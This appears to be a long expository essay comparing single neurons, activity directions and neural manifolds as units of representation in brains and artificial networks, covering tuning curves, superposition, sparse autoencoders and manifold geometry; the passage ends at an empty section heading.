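# Single neurons, neural manifolds and the units of representation in artificial networks

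## Neurons, directions and manifolds as units of description

Brains and artificial neural networks both hold information in the joint activity of many small elements. To explain how either works, researchers have to decide what counts as a single piece of that information, or a unit of representation. Neuroscientists first took the unit to be the single nerve cell. Over the past decade or so, many have turned to patterns of activity across populations of cells, and to the curved surfaces, called manifolds, that those patterns trace. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of artificial networks, made a similar change faster. They began with the artificial neuron, moved to directions in the space of a network's activity and then to manifolds, and in late 2026 several returned to the neuron.

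### One neuron and its tuning curve

A neuron sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which an experimenter can count with a fine electrode placed beside the cell. Suppose an animal watches a bar on a screen as the experimenter turns it to different angles. A neuron in the visual cortex might fire 40 times a second when the bar is upright, 20 times when it leans by 20 degrees, and hardly at all when it lies flat. A plot of the neuron's average response against the angle is called its tuning curve. Tuning curves can also use other variables, such as the speed of an arm, a place in a room or the value of a reward. Studying one neuron by itself in this way is called single-unit work, and the term also applies to neurons in artificial networks.

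Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex that fire when an edge appears before the animal. Results like theirs supported the neuron doctrine, which Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022) describe in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* as the claim that single neurons are the functional units of the nervous system as well as its structural ones. On this view, each cell's function is defined by its receptive field, the specific feature of the world that activates it, so a population of neurons should divide into categories of specialized cells.

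The British vision scientist Horace Barlow gave the doctrine its best-known form in 1972, as five "dogmas". The first, which Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces, is that a description of one cell's activity, its influence on other cells and its response to their influence is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". In the fourth, Barlow makes single neurons the functional units of perception, holding that what an animal perceives corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as the meaning of a word. The fifth is that fast firing in such a cell means high certainty that its feature is present. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* quotes a passage in which Barlow attributes a perception to "a rather small number of neurons" out of a very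 large and mostly silent population, rather than to a single cell. Each active cell still has its own meaning, which can be identified without reference to other cells.

The scheme fitted early visual cortex better than it fitted the areas that plan movements or combine information from different senses. Many neurons in those other areas show mixed selectivity, meaning that each responds to a combination of several task variables, so they cannot be sorted into specialists for single variables.

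### State spaces and neural manifolds

An experimenter who records three neurons at once might find them firing at 12, 30 and 5 spikes a second at some moment. These rates can be treated as the coordinates of a single point in a space with one axis per neuron, called the state space. As the animal reaches for something, the rates change and the point traces a path called a trajectory. Two hundred neurons need two hundred axes, which nobody can picture, but distances and angles are calculated in the same way. *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology* (Ebitz and Hayden, 2021) describes the shift from single-unit to population physiology as a change from plotting one cell's firing rate against time to plotting cells' firing rates against each other.

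Neurons influence one another and share inputs, so their rates rise and fall together, and most combinations of rates hardly ever occur. A neural manifold is a smooth surface in the state space that contains most of the activity that does occur. The Transmitter's *Neural manifolds*, an essay defending the idea, bases the definition on three assumptions: that population activity stays on a surface, that the surface is smooth and continuous, so that activity moves along it over time, and that the surface has fewer dimensions than the population has neurons.

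The essay illustrates what "dimensions" means in that last assumption with a bowl in the state space of three neurons. The bowl has an embedding dimension of three, because it is curved and no flat sheet contains it. Its intrinsic dimension is two, because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. A flat ring has an embedding dimension of two and an intrinsic dimension of one, since a single angle locates any point on it. If the ring buckles up and down like a bent bicycle wheel, its embedding dimension rises to three, but its intrinsic dimension stays at one.

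Much confusion over whether brain activity is "low-dimensional" comes from mixing up intrinsic dimension and embedding dimension. The manifold idea concerns only the intrinsic dimension, and it allows a surface so crumpled that its embedding takes up every available axis. Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common method of analysis, finds the directions along which the points spread out most and so fits a flat space to them. It would return three dimensions for the bowl, even though the bowl's surface is two-dimensional. It can also distort the shape of a strongly curved surface.

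Neuroscientists use the word manifold more loosely than mathematicians do. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point, and a finite set of noisy recordings cannot establish that neural states form such a space. Ebitz and Hayden use the word for the part of the state space that contains the observed states. Four separate clumps of points would count as a manifold under this usage, even though they don't form a smooth surface. Ebitz and Hayden also distinguish two versions of the manifold. One is the set of all states the brain could produce, which could be seen only by recording from every neuron indefinitely. The other is the set of states recorded from some neurons during a limited number of trials of one task. Experimenters can measure only the second, so the manifold they find may differ from one task to the next.

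A state space has directions as well as surfaces. If population activity shifts one way when an animal attends to the left and the opposite way when it attends to the right, Ebitz and Hayden call the line between the two a coding dimension. An observer can infer where the animal is attending from the population's position along that line. Cells whose own tuning curves look flat can contribute to this dimension, as strongly tuned cells do, so a population can carry a signal that examining its cells one by one would miss.

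The population doctrine is the belief that the population, not the neuron, is the fundamental unit of computation. Ebitz and Hayden build it from five concepts: state spaces, manifolds, coding dimensions, subspaces (flat slices of the state space) and dynamics (the rules by which one state leads to the next). Its roots include Donald Hebb's 1949 writing on assemblies of cells and a 1986 study in which Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues read the direction of an arm movement from the combined activity of many motor neurons. Ebitz and Hayden see the shared set of concepts and the way of interpreting data as new. Earlier physiologists would have seen a handful of recorded neurons as a sample of separate units, whereas the doctrine treats them as a partial view of the whole manifold.

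### Neurons and features in artificial networks

An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight set during training, adds the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output, called the activation, is the counterpart of a biological neuron's firing rate. The activations of a whole layer are again a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

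Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps for each token a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. The layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), work on each token separately. They read the residual stream, compute the activations of a set of hidden neurons, and add the result back. "Neuron" in a transformer usually means one of these hidden units. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Every neuron therefore has a direction too, so any contrast between neurons and directions has to specify which directions are meant.

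In principle, the axes of the hidden layer are special in a way that the axes of the residual stream are not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the difference with a thought experiment. Suppose we multiply a representation by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the weights that read it next. If everything that reads and writes the representation is linear, the model computes exactly what it did before, so the original axes had no special meaning. This no longer holds when a nonlinearity is applied to each neuron separately. For example, two ReLU neurons turn the inputs (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Axes that the network's own operations single out in this way form a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues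 use the word "neuron" only for these axes. A nerve cell has its own firing threshold, so by the same criterion the neuron axes of a brain are privileged too.

A few coordinates of the transformer residual stream carry values up to twenty times larger than any others, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary, as the theory implies. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes these large values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update of each weight separately.

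A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask what a neuron represents, but many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) equates polysemanticity with what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity, but the terms match only roughly. A biological neuron with mixed selectivity combines variables that belong to one task, whereas "polysemantic" implies that the things a neuron responds to are unrelated. Both labels also depend on what the observer counts as one thing. A cell that tracks an animal's position looks selective if position counts as one variable, but Vaccari and colleagues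 note that position can be split into two coordinates, and the cell would then look mixed.

What, then, would a clean unit be? Interpretability researchers call it a feature, and they have had trouble saying more. The definition that Elhage and colleagues had in mind, without much attachment to it, is roughly a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. In the broadest sense a feature is a unit of representation in an artificial network, whatever its geometry turns out to be. The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about that geometry: features are directions in activation space, and they add together. If feature 1 has the direction **W**₁ and is present with strength *x*₁, and so on for the others, the activation vector is

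*x*₁**W**₁ + *x*₂**W**₂ + *x*₃**W**₃ + …

A familiar example of features as directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on the weak one, which hardly anything could refute.

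If features are directions, a layer can store more of them than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. For example, a layer with two dimensions can store five features as arrows 72 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either neighbouring arrow gives 0.31 and a reading along either of the far arrows gives −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting a small constant beforehand removes the 0.31 as well. But when two features that are not neighbours occur together, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues stored only the two most important of five features when the features were usually present, and stored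 more when the features became sparse enough.

Superposition is one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the axes "chosen by the architecture need not match the feature directions chosen by training", so one axis can overlap with several features. Bricken and colleagues work out a case without superposition, in which a single neuron is either on or off and there are four equally likely features. Exactly one feature occurs at a time, and each requires a different next-token prediction. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron. In October 2026, Cammarata went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that superposition had been the wrong explanation for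 the classic polysemantic neurons of image models.

Researchers who accept superposition need a way to find the directions, and since 2023 their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Given an activation vector **x**, it computes a strength *f*ᵢ for every direction **d**ᵢ in the dictionary, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector as **b** + Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ, where **b** is a constant offset. Training minimises

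‖**x** − **b** − Σ *f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|.

The first term penalises a poor copy, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

Some concepts do not fit on a single direction. The days of the week form a cycle, but a quantity that only grows along one direction never returns to its starting point. Lee and colleagues list studies that found the days on a circle in two language models and numbers on a spiral in others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports smooth curved shapes for age, temperature and colour in a version of the language model Llama. Such a shape is a feature manifold, a curved low-dimensional set of activations along which one concept varies. Bhalla and colleagues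 concede that the word manifold is "partly convention" and "partly hope" here too. A sparse autoencoder can still copy the shape by tiling it with many directions, each active on its own patch.

Feature manifolds contradict only part of the linear representation hypothesis. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread splits the hypothesis into two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are mathematically linear, and treats the second as much more fundamental. Bhalla and colleagues drop the first claim but still assume that features add. In their model, an activation vector is a sum of points, one from each manifold whose concept is present. If every manifold is a straight ray, the sum reduces to the formula above, which makes a direction the simplest kind of manifold.

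### Three candidates and three senses of "real"

The neuron, the direction (a coding dimension in a brain) and the manifold are the three candidates for the unit of representation in both brains and artificial networks. All three can describe the same recordings, because a point on a manifold is also a sum of directions and a list of single-neuron activities. Researchers disagree about which is the real unit, and they use "real" in at least three senses.

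In one sense, the best unit is the one that lets an observer describe and predict the activity most briefly. Bricken and colleagues left open whether features are anything more than "a convenient post-hoc description", and a description can be convenient without being unique. The ranking of units can also depend on the measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, so the description becomes sparser but longer.

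A second meaning concerns what the system itself computes with. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* applies it to Hubel and Wiesel's cells. Saying that one such cell represents an edge assumes that other parts of the brain use that cell's firing, when they might instead use the pattern across many cells or the timing of the first spikes. For populations, similarly, Ebitz and Hayden observe that experimenters can read the value of an option from the activity of many brain regions, but that this signal may be a by-product of choosing and not used by anything else in the brain. The choice of meaning can also change whether a neuron counts as polysemantic. The usual test counts it as polysemantic if it fires on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what neurons in language models add to the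 output, and found that in about 99% or more of the cases they sampled, a neuron did not contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

The third meaning concerns which unit an account of the system must mention to explain what the system does. Barlow's first dogma is a claim of this kind, that a description of single cells and their interactions is complete enough. The vision theorist David Marr agreed with Barlow that nothing else in the brain monitors what the cells are doing. His objection, which Information Philosopher also reproduces, was that the dogma leaves out the theory of what the cells compute. The Transmitter essay compares a purely cellular account to summarizing an article by listing the dictionary definition of every word in it. Philosophers debate the same question when they contrast a Sherringtonian view, based on cells and their connections, with a Hopfieldian one, based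 on state spaces.

A writer can favour one unit for computation and another for explanation. Bricken and colleagues call the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network but deny that it is a natural unit for human understanding. The Transmitter essay accepts the neuron as a fundamental computational unit of the brain but places the explanation of behaviour at the level of the population. The population doctrine of Ebitz and Hayden goes further and makes the population the unit of computation, a claim that a defender of neural manifolds can reject.

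## How tuning curves and manifolds are related mathematically

Tuning curves and manifolds can both be read from a table of neurons' average responses to a bar shown at different angles, with one row for each neuron and one column for each angle. Each row is a tuning curve, and each column is a point in the state space. Taken in order, the columns trace the manifold. Rows and columns hold the same numbers, so the full set of tuning curves determines the manifold. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) shows that the tuning curves cannot be recovered from the manifold's shape alone, because many different sets of tuning curves give exactly the same shape.

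The columns form a smooth manifold only if the tuning curves are smooth and no two angles produce the same response in every neuron. Two neurons with sinusoidal tuning curves whose peaks lie 90 degrees apart trace a perfect circle, and moving the peaks further apart stretches the circle into an ellipse. Other pairs of tuning curves trace a line that crosses itself, so two angles share one point. A third neuron can separate those angles by responding differently to each. The tuning curves must also cover every variable that affects the neurons' activity. If that activity depends on how alert the animal is, and the table has no columns for alertness, the real manifold has a dimension that is missing from the table.

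### One angle coded in two ways

Take a ring of N neurons whose preferred angles φ₁, φ₂, … lie at even intervals around the circle, and suppose that neuron *i* responds to the angle θ with

*r*ᵢ(θ) = 1 + cos(θ − φᵢ) = 1 + cos θ cos φᵢ + sin θ sin φᵢ.

Each neuron responds at strength 2 to its preferred angle and does not respond to the opposite one. On the right-hand side, the angle appears only through cos θ and sin θ, so the whole population's activity depends on just these two numbers. As the angle completes a full turn, the point in state space therefore traces a circle in a plane, with radius √(N/2), or about 7.07 for 100 neurons.

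The participation ratio turns the variances λ along the principal components into one number that estimates how many directions matter:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + λ₃² + …).

If *k* directions have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is *k*. The circle has equal variance in two directions, so its ratio is 2.

A downstream neuron computes a linear readout when it multiplies each response by a weight and adds up the results. For this population, every linear readout has the form *a* + *b* cos(θ − ψ), a sinusoid plus a constant. The weights set the height of the sinusoid and the position of its peak, but they cannot make it narrower. They also cannot make the readout high at both 0 and 180 degrees and low at both 90 and 270, because its values at any two opposite angles average to *a*.

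Now replace the cosines with narrow bumps, each a Gaussian with a width of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees:

*r*ᵢ(θ) = exp(−(θ − φᵢ)² / (2 × 0.2²)).

The intrinsic dimension is still 1, but a turn of about 60 degrees now silences almost all the neurons that were active and activates others, and the curve keeps bending into new directions. When N is large, the variances come in equal pairs, one for each whole number *p* = 1, 2, 3, ..., and are proportional to exp(−0.04*p*²), which begins 0.96, 0.85, 0.70, 0.53. The participation ratio is about 12, and capturing 95% of the variance takes 14 principal components.

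The extra dimensions let a linear readout produce more functions of the angle. At 34 degrees from its preferred angle, the response of a single narrowly tuned neuron has fallen to about 1% of its peak, whereas the sinusoid has lost less than a fifth of its amplitude. Adding the responses of two neurons that prefer 0 and 180 degrees gives a readout that is high at both angles and low in between.

In the narrow code, however, distance in the state space carries less information about how different two angles are. Two angles 30 degrees apart already lie 91% as far from each other as two angles 90 degrees apart, compared with 37% in the cosine code. Kriegeskorte and Wei call narrow codes "splitters" and wide ones "lumpers".

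### Common codes give strongly curved manifolds

De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, showed that the narrow ring is typical. They studied a population's linear dimension, which is the number of principal components that account for a fixed share of the variance, such as 95%. For neurons with bumps of the same shape around different preferred values of one variable, the linear dimension grows in proportion to 1/width. Halving the width of the bumps in the ring from 0.2 to 0.1 radians raises it from 14 to about 28. This happens because the variances along the principal components are the Fourier transform of the overlap between tuning curves. A narrow function always has a broad Fourier transform, which is also why a short click contains more frequencies than a long hum.

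The effect is much larger when neurons respond to several variables at once. If each neuron has a 0.2-radian bump for a combination of two angles, the participation ratio is about 157, and with three angles it is about 1,970, although the intrinsic dimensions are 2 and 3. De and Chaudhuri found more generally that linear dimension grows at least exponentially with intrinsic dimension. A population with fairly broad Gaussian tuning to eight variables needs more than 600,000 components to account for 95% of its variance.

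The growth does not require bump-shaped tuning curves. De and Chaudhuri proved a similar result for multiplicative tuning, in which a neuron's response is a product of separate factors, as when attention scales a visual response up or down. Their result holds even when each factor only rises or only falls, so that no neuron's response is confined to a small patch.

These results assume idealized populations with shared tuning shapes and no noise. Noise would only add dimensions. In a real recording, the linear dimension can't exceed the number of neurons, so a small sample can hide most of the curvature. De and Chaudhuri also name systems where the problem is mild, such as head direction cells, which fire when the animal faces a particular way and have broad tuning. Some place cells, which fire when a rat is in a particular spot, are much more selective and fire in less than 1% of a large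 enclosure.

A large number of principal components is therefore poor evidence against a low-dimensional manifold. A small number is more useful because it limits how single neurons can be tuned. If a large population with tuning of this kind fills only a few principal components, its neurons must be broadly tuned.

### Rotating the state space

Kriegeskorte and Wei define the geometry of a code by the distances between all pairs of points on the manifold. If we rotate all the points in the state space, replacing each activity vector **r** with *R***r**, where *R* is a rotation matrix, these distances stay the same. The output of every linear readout also stays the same if we apply the same rotation to its weights, because (*R***w**)·(*R***r**) = **w**·**r**. But the tuning curves change, because each new one is a weighted sum of the old ones and may not resemble any of them.

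The ring of 100 cosine neurons shows how much tuning curves can change when the manifold is rotated. If we rotate the circle into the plane of the first two neurons and shift it so that no response is negative, neuron 1 responds with 7.07(1 + cos θ), neuron 2 with 7.07(1 + sin θ), and the other 98 stay silent. The circle keeps the same radius, and a readout can extract the same functions of the angle from it. But an experimenter who recorded cells one at a time would find 100 equally strongly tuned cells in the first population, and two strongly tuned cells and 98 silent ones in the second.

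A tuning curve is the projection of the manifold onto one neuron's axis. The manifold's geometry does not determine which axes belong to neurons, so it cannot show whether a few cells or many carry the information. This is the strongest mathematical argument for treating the population as the unit of description, since any measure that depends only on distances and linear readouts is the same whichever axes belong to neurons.

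### What ties a code to its neurons

The argument assumes that all orientations of the manifold are equally available and equally good. Four properties of real neurons make them unequal, and the two versions of the ring illustrate three of these.

The first is the range of firing rates. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate or above some maximum, so the possible states fill a box with one corner at the origin, and a manifold may fit in the box at some orientations but not others. In the original ring, each neuron produces between 0 and 2 spikes in a short time window. The rotated ring must be shifted to avoid negative rates, and its two active neurons must then reach 14 spikes in the same window.

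Noise also distinguishes the original ring from the rotated one. A rotation leaves the code's precision unchanged only if the noise is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the stimulus. Spike counts are closer to Poisson noise, in which the variance of a neuron's count equals its mean. Under Poisson noise, Fisher information, a standard measure of how well a code separates neighbouring values, is the sum over neurons of the squared slope of each tuning curve divided by that neuron's rate. It is 100 at every angle for the original ring, but for the rotated ring it averages 14 and ranges from 4 to 24. If the noise were the same in every neuron, it would be 50 for both rings.

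To handle Poisson noise, Kriegeskorte and Wei take the square root of each neuron's response, which makes the noise roughly equal everywhere, and then measure distances. This corrects the geometry, but the square root is applied to each neuron separately, so the calculation depends on the neuron axes even before the distances are measured. They also leave open whether a suitable transformation exists for every kind of noise.

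The third consideration is energy, since every spike uses some. The original ring uses 100 spikes per window and the rotated one about 14 on average, so the rotated code would be better if only energy mattered. But it is also less precise, because under Poisson noise the two codes carry the same average Fisher information per spike.

The last property is the nonlinearity that each neuron applies to its own input. A ReLU neuron can output only a rectified sum of its inputs, and a rotated set of tuning curves generally does not have that form, so the neuron axes form a privileged basis. Learning may favour some tuning curves for the same reason. Kriegeskorte and Wei cite recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back onto one another, that developed bell-shaped tuning when researchers trained them to track head direction. Nonlinearities in later layers do not by themselves favour one orientation,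 because a later layer with freely adjustable weights can undo any rotation. Limited wiring does have a similar effect on the receiving side, since a cell with inputs from only part of the population benefits if that part contains the information it needs.

This shows that neuron axes can matter to a system, but not that the neuron doctrine is correct. We need recordings to establish how much the axes matter.

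### How wiring produces a manifold

Tuning curves describe activity but don't explain why it stays on a manifold. *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) reviews two kinds of wiring that would keep it there.

The older one is the ring attractor, a model of how a brain could track the direction an animal is facing. It places neurons around a circle in order of preferred direction. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits all the others equally. The local excitation sustains a bump of activity without any input, and the shared inhibition prevents a second bump from forming. Every neuron has the same pattern of connections, shifted around the ring, so if the bump is stable at one position, it is stable at every position. These stable states form a one-dimensional ring in the state space, and activity that strays from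 the ring returns to it. Two other groups of cells move the bump when the animal turns. Each group receives input from the ring neurons and sends output to their neighbours on one side. Experiments on flies have confirmed this design cell by cell.

The second kind is the low-rank network. In the simplest case, two lists of numbers, **m** and **n**, determine all the connections. The weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼ, so the full matrix is **mn**ᵀ. With 1,000 neurons, the matrix has a million entries, all determined by 2,000 numbers. Take three neurons with **m** = (1, 2, 0) and **n** = (0, 1, 1). If their activity is (*a*, *b*, *c*), the input they send one another is (*b* + *c*) × (1, 2, 0). This recurrent input always points along **m**, and **n** affects only its strength. If the outside input arrives along **n**, the total input to the population stays in the plane of **m**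 and **n**, and activity along **n** drives activity along **m**. Adding a few more terms of the same form adds a few more directions, and theorists have built such networks to solve various cognitive tasks. Each neuron's nonlinearity can bend the plane of inputs into a curved surface of firing rates.

Wiring can be both ring-shaped and low-rank. For example, if the connection between two neurons on the ring has strength cos(φᵢ − φⱼ), it equals cos φᵢ cos φⱼ + sin φᵢ sin φⱼ, which is a sum of two terms of the form *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼ. If each neuron excites only its closest neighbours, the connectivity matrix can have a high rank, although one neuron's connections still determine all the others.

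The rotation argument also applies to circuits with low-rank wiring. Langdon and colleagues describe a small circuit with connections *A* hidden inside a large linear network with connections *J* = *QAQ*ᵀ, where each column of *Q* is a population activity pattern corresponding to one node of the small circuit. Rotating *Q* to *RQ* changes the connections and tuning of individual neurons but not how the hidden circuit works. In such a network, excitation and inhibition are intelligible only as interactions between patterns of activity.

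Brains are not linear, and Langdon and colleagues say it is unknown whether low-rank wiring produces the manifolds found in the cortex. A manifold also doesn't identify the circuit that produces it. A ring can arise from local excitation or from structured inhibition between the heading cells and the cells that rotate the bump of activity. Two recurrent networks trained on the same task can have similar low-dimensional activity but different connections. In some trained networks that track position, any one neuron's connections look random. The pattern of local excitation and broad inhibition appears only after researchers sort the neurons by function and average over many of them.

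### Sums of manifolds in a language model

Like a neuron, each direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary has a tuning curve, because its strength varies with the input. The same manifold may be compatible with many dictionaries. The relation between tuning and geometry is more complicated in language models, because their activations seem to contain several manifolds at once.

Bhalla and colleagues describe this situation with a model they call an additive mixture of manifolds:

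**x** = Σ *f*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ), summed over the few concepts present in the input.

Here *m*ᵢ is a position on the manifold of concept *i*, and *f*ᵢ maps that position into the activation space. Each manifold has embedding dimension *k*ᵢ, and the manifolds are in superposition when the sum of the *k*ᵢ exceeds the dimension of the layer. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

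A local measurement can distinguish rays from curves. Moving along a ray only makes the vector longer, so the vector points along the manifold. Moving around a circle centred on the origin changes the vector at right angles to itself. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, used this difference to split activations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. They trained a network with a 16-dimensional residual stream to add numbers modulo 53, which it did using two circles, and to copy a sparse list of eight numbers. Keeping only the part along the manifold preserved the copying but reduced the addition to chance, while keeping only the perpendicular part preserved the addition and ruined the copying. The split was clean partly because the circles were nearly perfect and the space had spare dimensions, and Mackey and colleagues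 warn that activations on other curved shapes can have a component along the manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a sparse autoencoder can represent a manifold. In compact capture, a fixed group of at most *k* dictionary directions reconstructs every point, serving as coordinate axes. In shattering, each direction is active on its own patch, so different directions become active in turn along the manifold, as place cells do when a rat crosses a room. In dilution, several directions with overlapping patches are active at each point, and no small group reconstructs the whole manifold. Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. All three can reconstruct the activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to tell which one has occurred.

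Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions under which compact capture must occur:

- The manifold lies in a flat space of *k* dimensions, and exactly *k* directions in the dictionary span that space.
- No two directions in the dictionary are too similar: the cosine of the angle between any pair is below 1/(2*k* − 1).
- The autoencoder copies points on the manifold with a small error.

For a circle, the second condition requires every pair of directions in the dictionary to be more than about 70 degrees apart. For a ring of narrow bumps that needs 14 dimensions, the minimum is about 88 degrees. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealized search procedure that chooses the active directions one by one. This procedure can use negative strengths, which a ReLU encoder cannot. With only positive strengths, two directions reach just a wedge of the plane they span. The ban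 on negative values, which makes some orientations of a brain's manifold impossible, therefore means that an autoencoder needs more directions to capture a manifold compactly.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the framework on synthetic data with known structure. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices, in a 128-dimensional space, and made each data point by adding positions on a few of them. They then trained autoencoders with 512 directions, varying how many could be active at once from 3 to 25. Compact capture was best with around 4 active directions. With fewer, the shapes shattered, and with more, they became diluted. The values of *k* for the 48 shapes add up to roughly 128, the dimension of the space, so the test reaches only the edge of superposition, short of the crowding that many researchers expect in language models.

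In Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, the autoencoders were in the diluted regime. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of autoencoder on one layer, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 directions. For each known manifold, they added directions one at a time in order of usefulness and measured how well the group reconstructed the manifold. The reconstruction kept improving well past *k* directions before it levelled off.

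The tuning curves of individual directions resembled those of cells in a brain. On the manifold for years, some directions responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this research took place, gives an example from the temperature manifold. A direction labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the manifold, and a direction labelled as extreme heat is active at the opposite end. Each label is accurate for its own part of the manifold, but neither indicates that the two parts belong to one scale.

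The closest parallel to the rotation argument came from a comparison between autoencoders. Different types of autoencoder learned dictionaries whose directions matched poorly, but they agreed closely when Bhalla and colleagues compared only how the directions responded along a known manifold. Because the manifold was stable across dictionaries while its units were not, this result weakens the case for treating any one dictionary direction as a real unit, although it does not show that the language model itself computes with the manifold.

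If the units are scattered, an observer has to regroup them. Bhalla and colleagues did this with an Ising model, a statistical model from physics. It estimates whether each pair of directions tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after removing the effects of all the other directions. Links within a group are mostly positive under compact capture, mostly negative under shattering, and mixed under dilution. The method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping directions by how similarly they point failed, as expected if neighbouring tiles need not be parallel. The comparison between the two methods used only the top three directions from each of three manifolds, and Bhalla and colleagues call the regrouping a workaround.

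### Why an autoencoder may favour tiling

One reason training can assign dozens of directions to a circle that needs only a few is the penalty on the total strength of the active directions. If four directions at right angles copy points on a circle of radius 1, a point midway between two of them needs a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. With eight directions the total at a midpoint is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Each extra direction lowers the penalty a little without making the copy worse. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on this circle and found that the loss continued to fall until dozens of directions covered it.

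They were concerned that these extra tiles use up directions that could represent rarer features. They modelled training as dividing a fixed number of directions among features, and assumed for simplicity that each direction serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. Suppose that the *i*th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+α), and that the loss on a manifold with *n* directions is proportional to *n*^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller, the gain from adding another tile to a common manifold falls so slowly that it exceeds the gain from giving a rare feature its first direction. In one simulation with a single manifold of this kind, an autoencoder with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

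Michaud and colleagues also found strong reason to doubt that this happens in practice. When they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a concept varied in intensity, the tiling disappeared. The loss levelled off at about two directions per dimension, one for each sign, which is close to compact capture. A likely reason is that each unit in a ReLU encoder is active on one side of a straight boundary. A boundary that cuts off a 30-degree arc of a circle of radius 1 misses a circle of radius 0.5 completely and cuts off about 120 degrees of a circle of radius 2, so the unit cannot respond to the same narrow range of angles at every distance.

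The evidence from trained models is mixed. Heavy tiling should produce many nearly parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues found few in autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2, and in the near-duplicate pairs they examined closely, one direction was never active. They found many more in an autoencoder for an image model, but these could simply be duplicates. The dilution in Llama shows that tiling occurs in a language model, but not that it crowds out other features.

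The small network of Mackey and colleagues is the closest to a direct example. Its two circles together form a torus in four dimensions. By the rule of two directions per dimension, about eight would have been enough for the torus, but an autoencoder with 28 directions used 22 to tile it. That left six for the eight-dimensional list of numbers that the network also had to copy.

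## Evidence from recording one unit at a time

A single-unit recording provides one row of the table in which each row is a neuron's tuning curve and each column is a point on a manifold. For decades neuroscientists had little other data, because an electrode could record only one cell or a few at a time. They built an account of the cortex from thousands of these recordings, and it was much clearer for some areas than for others.

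### Orientation cells and concept cells

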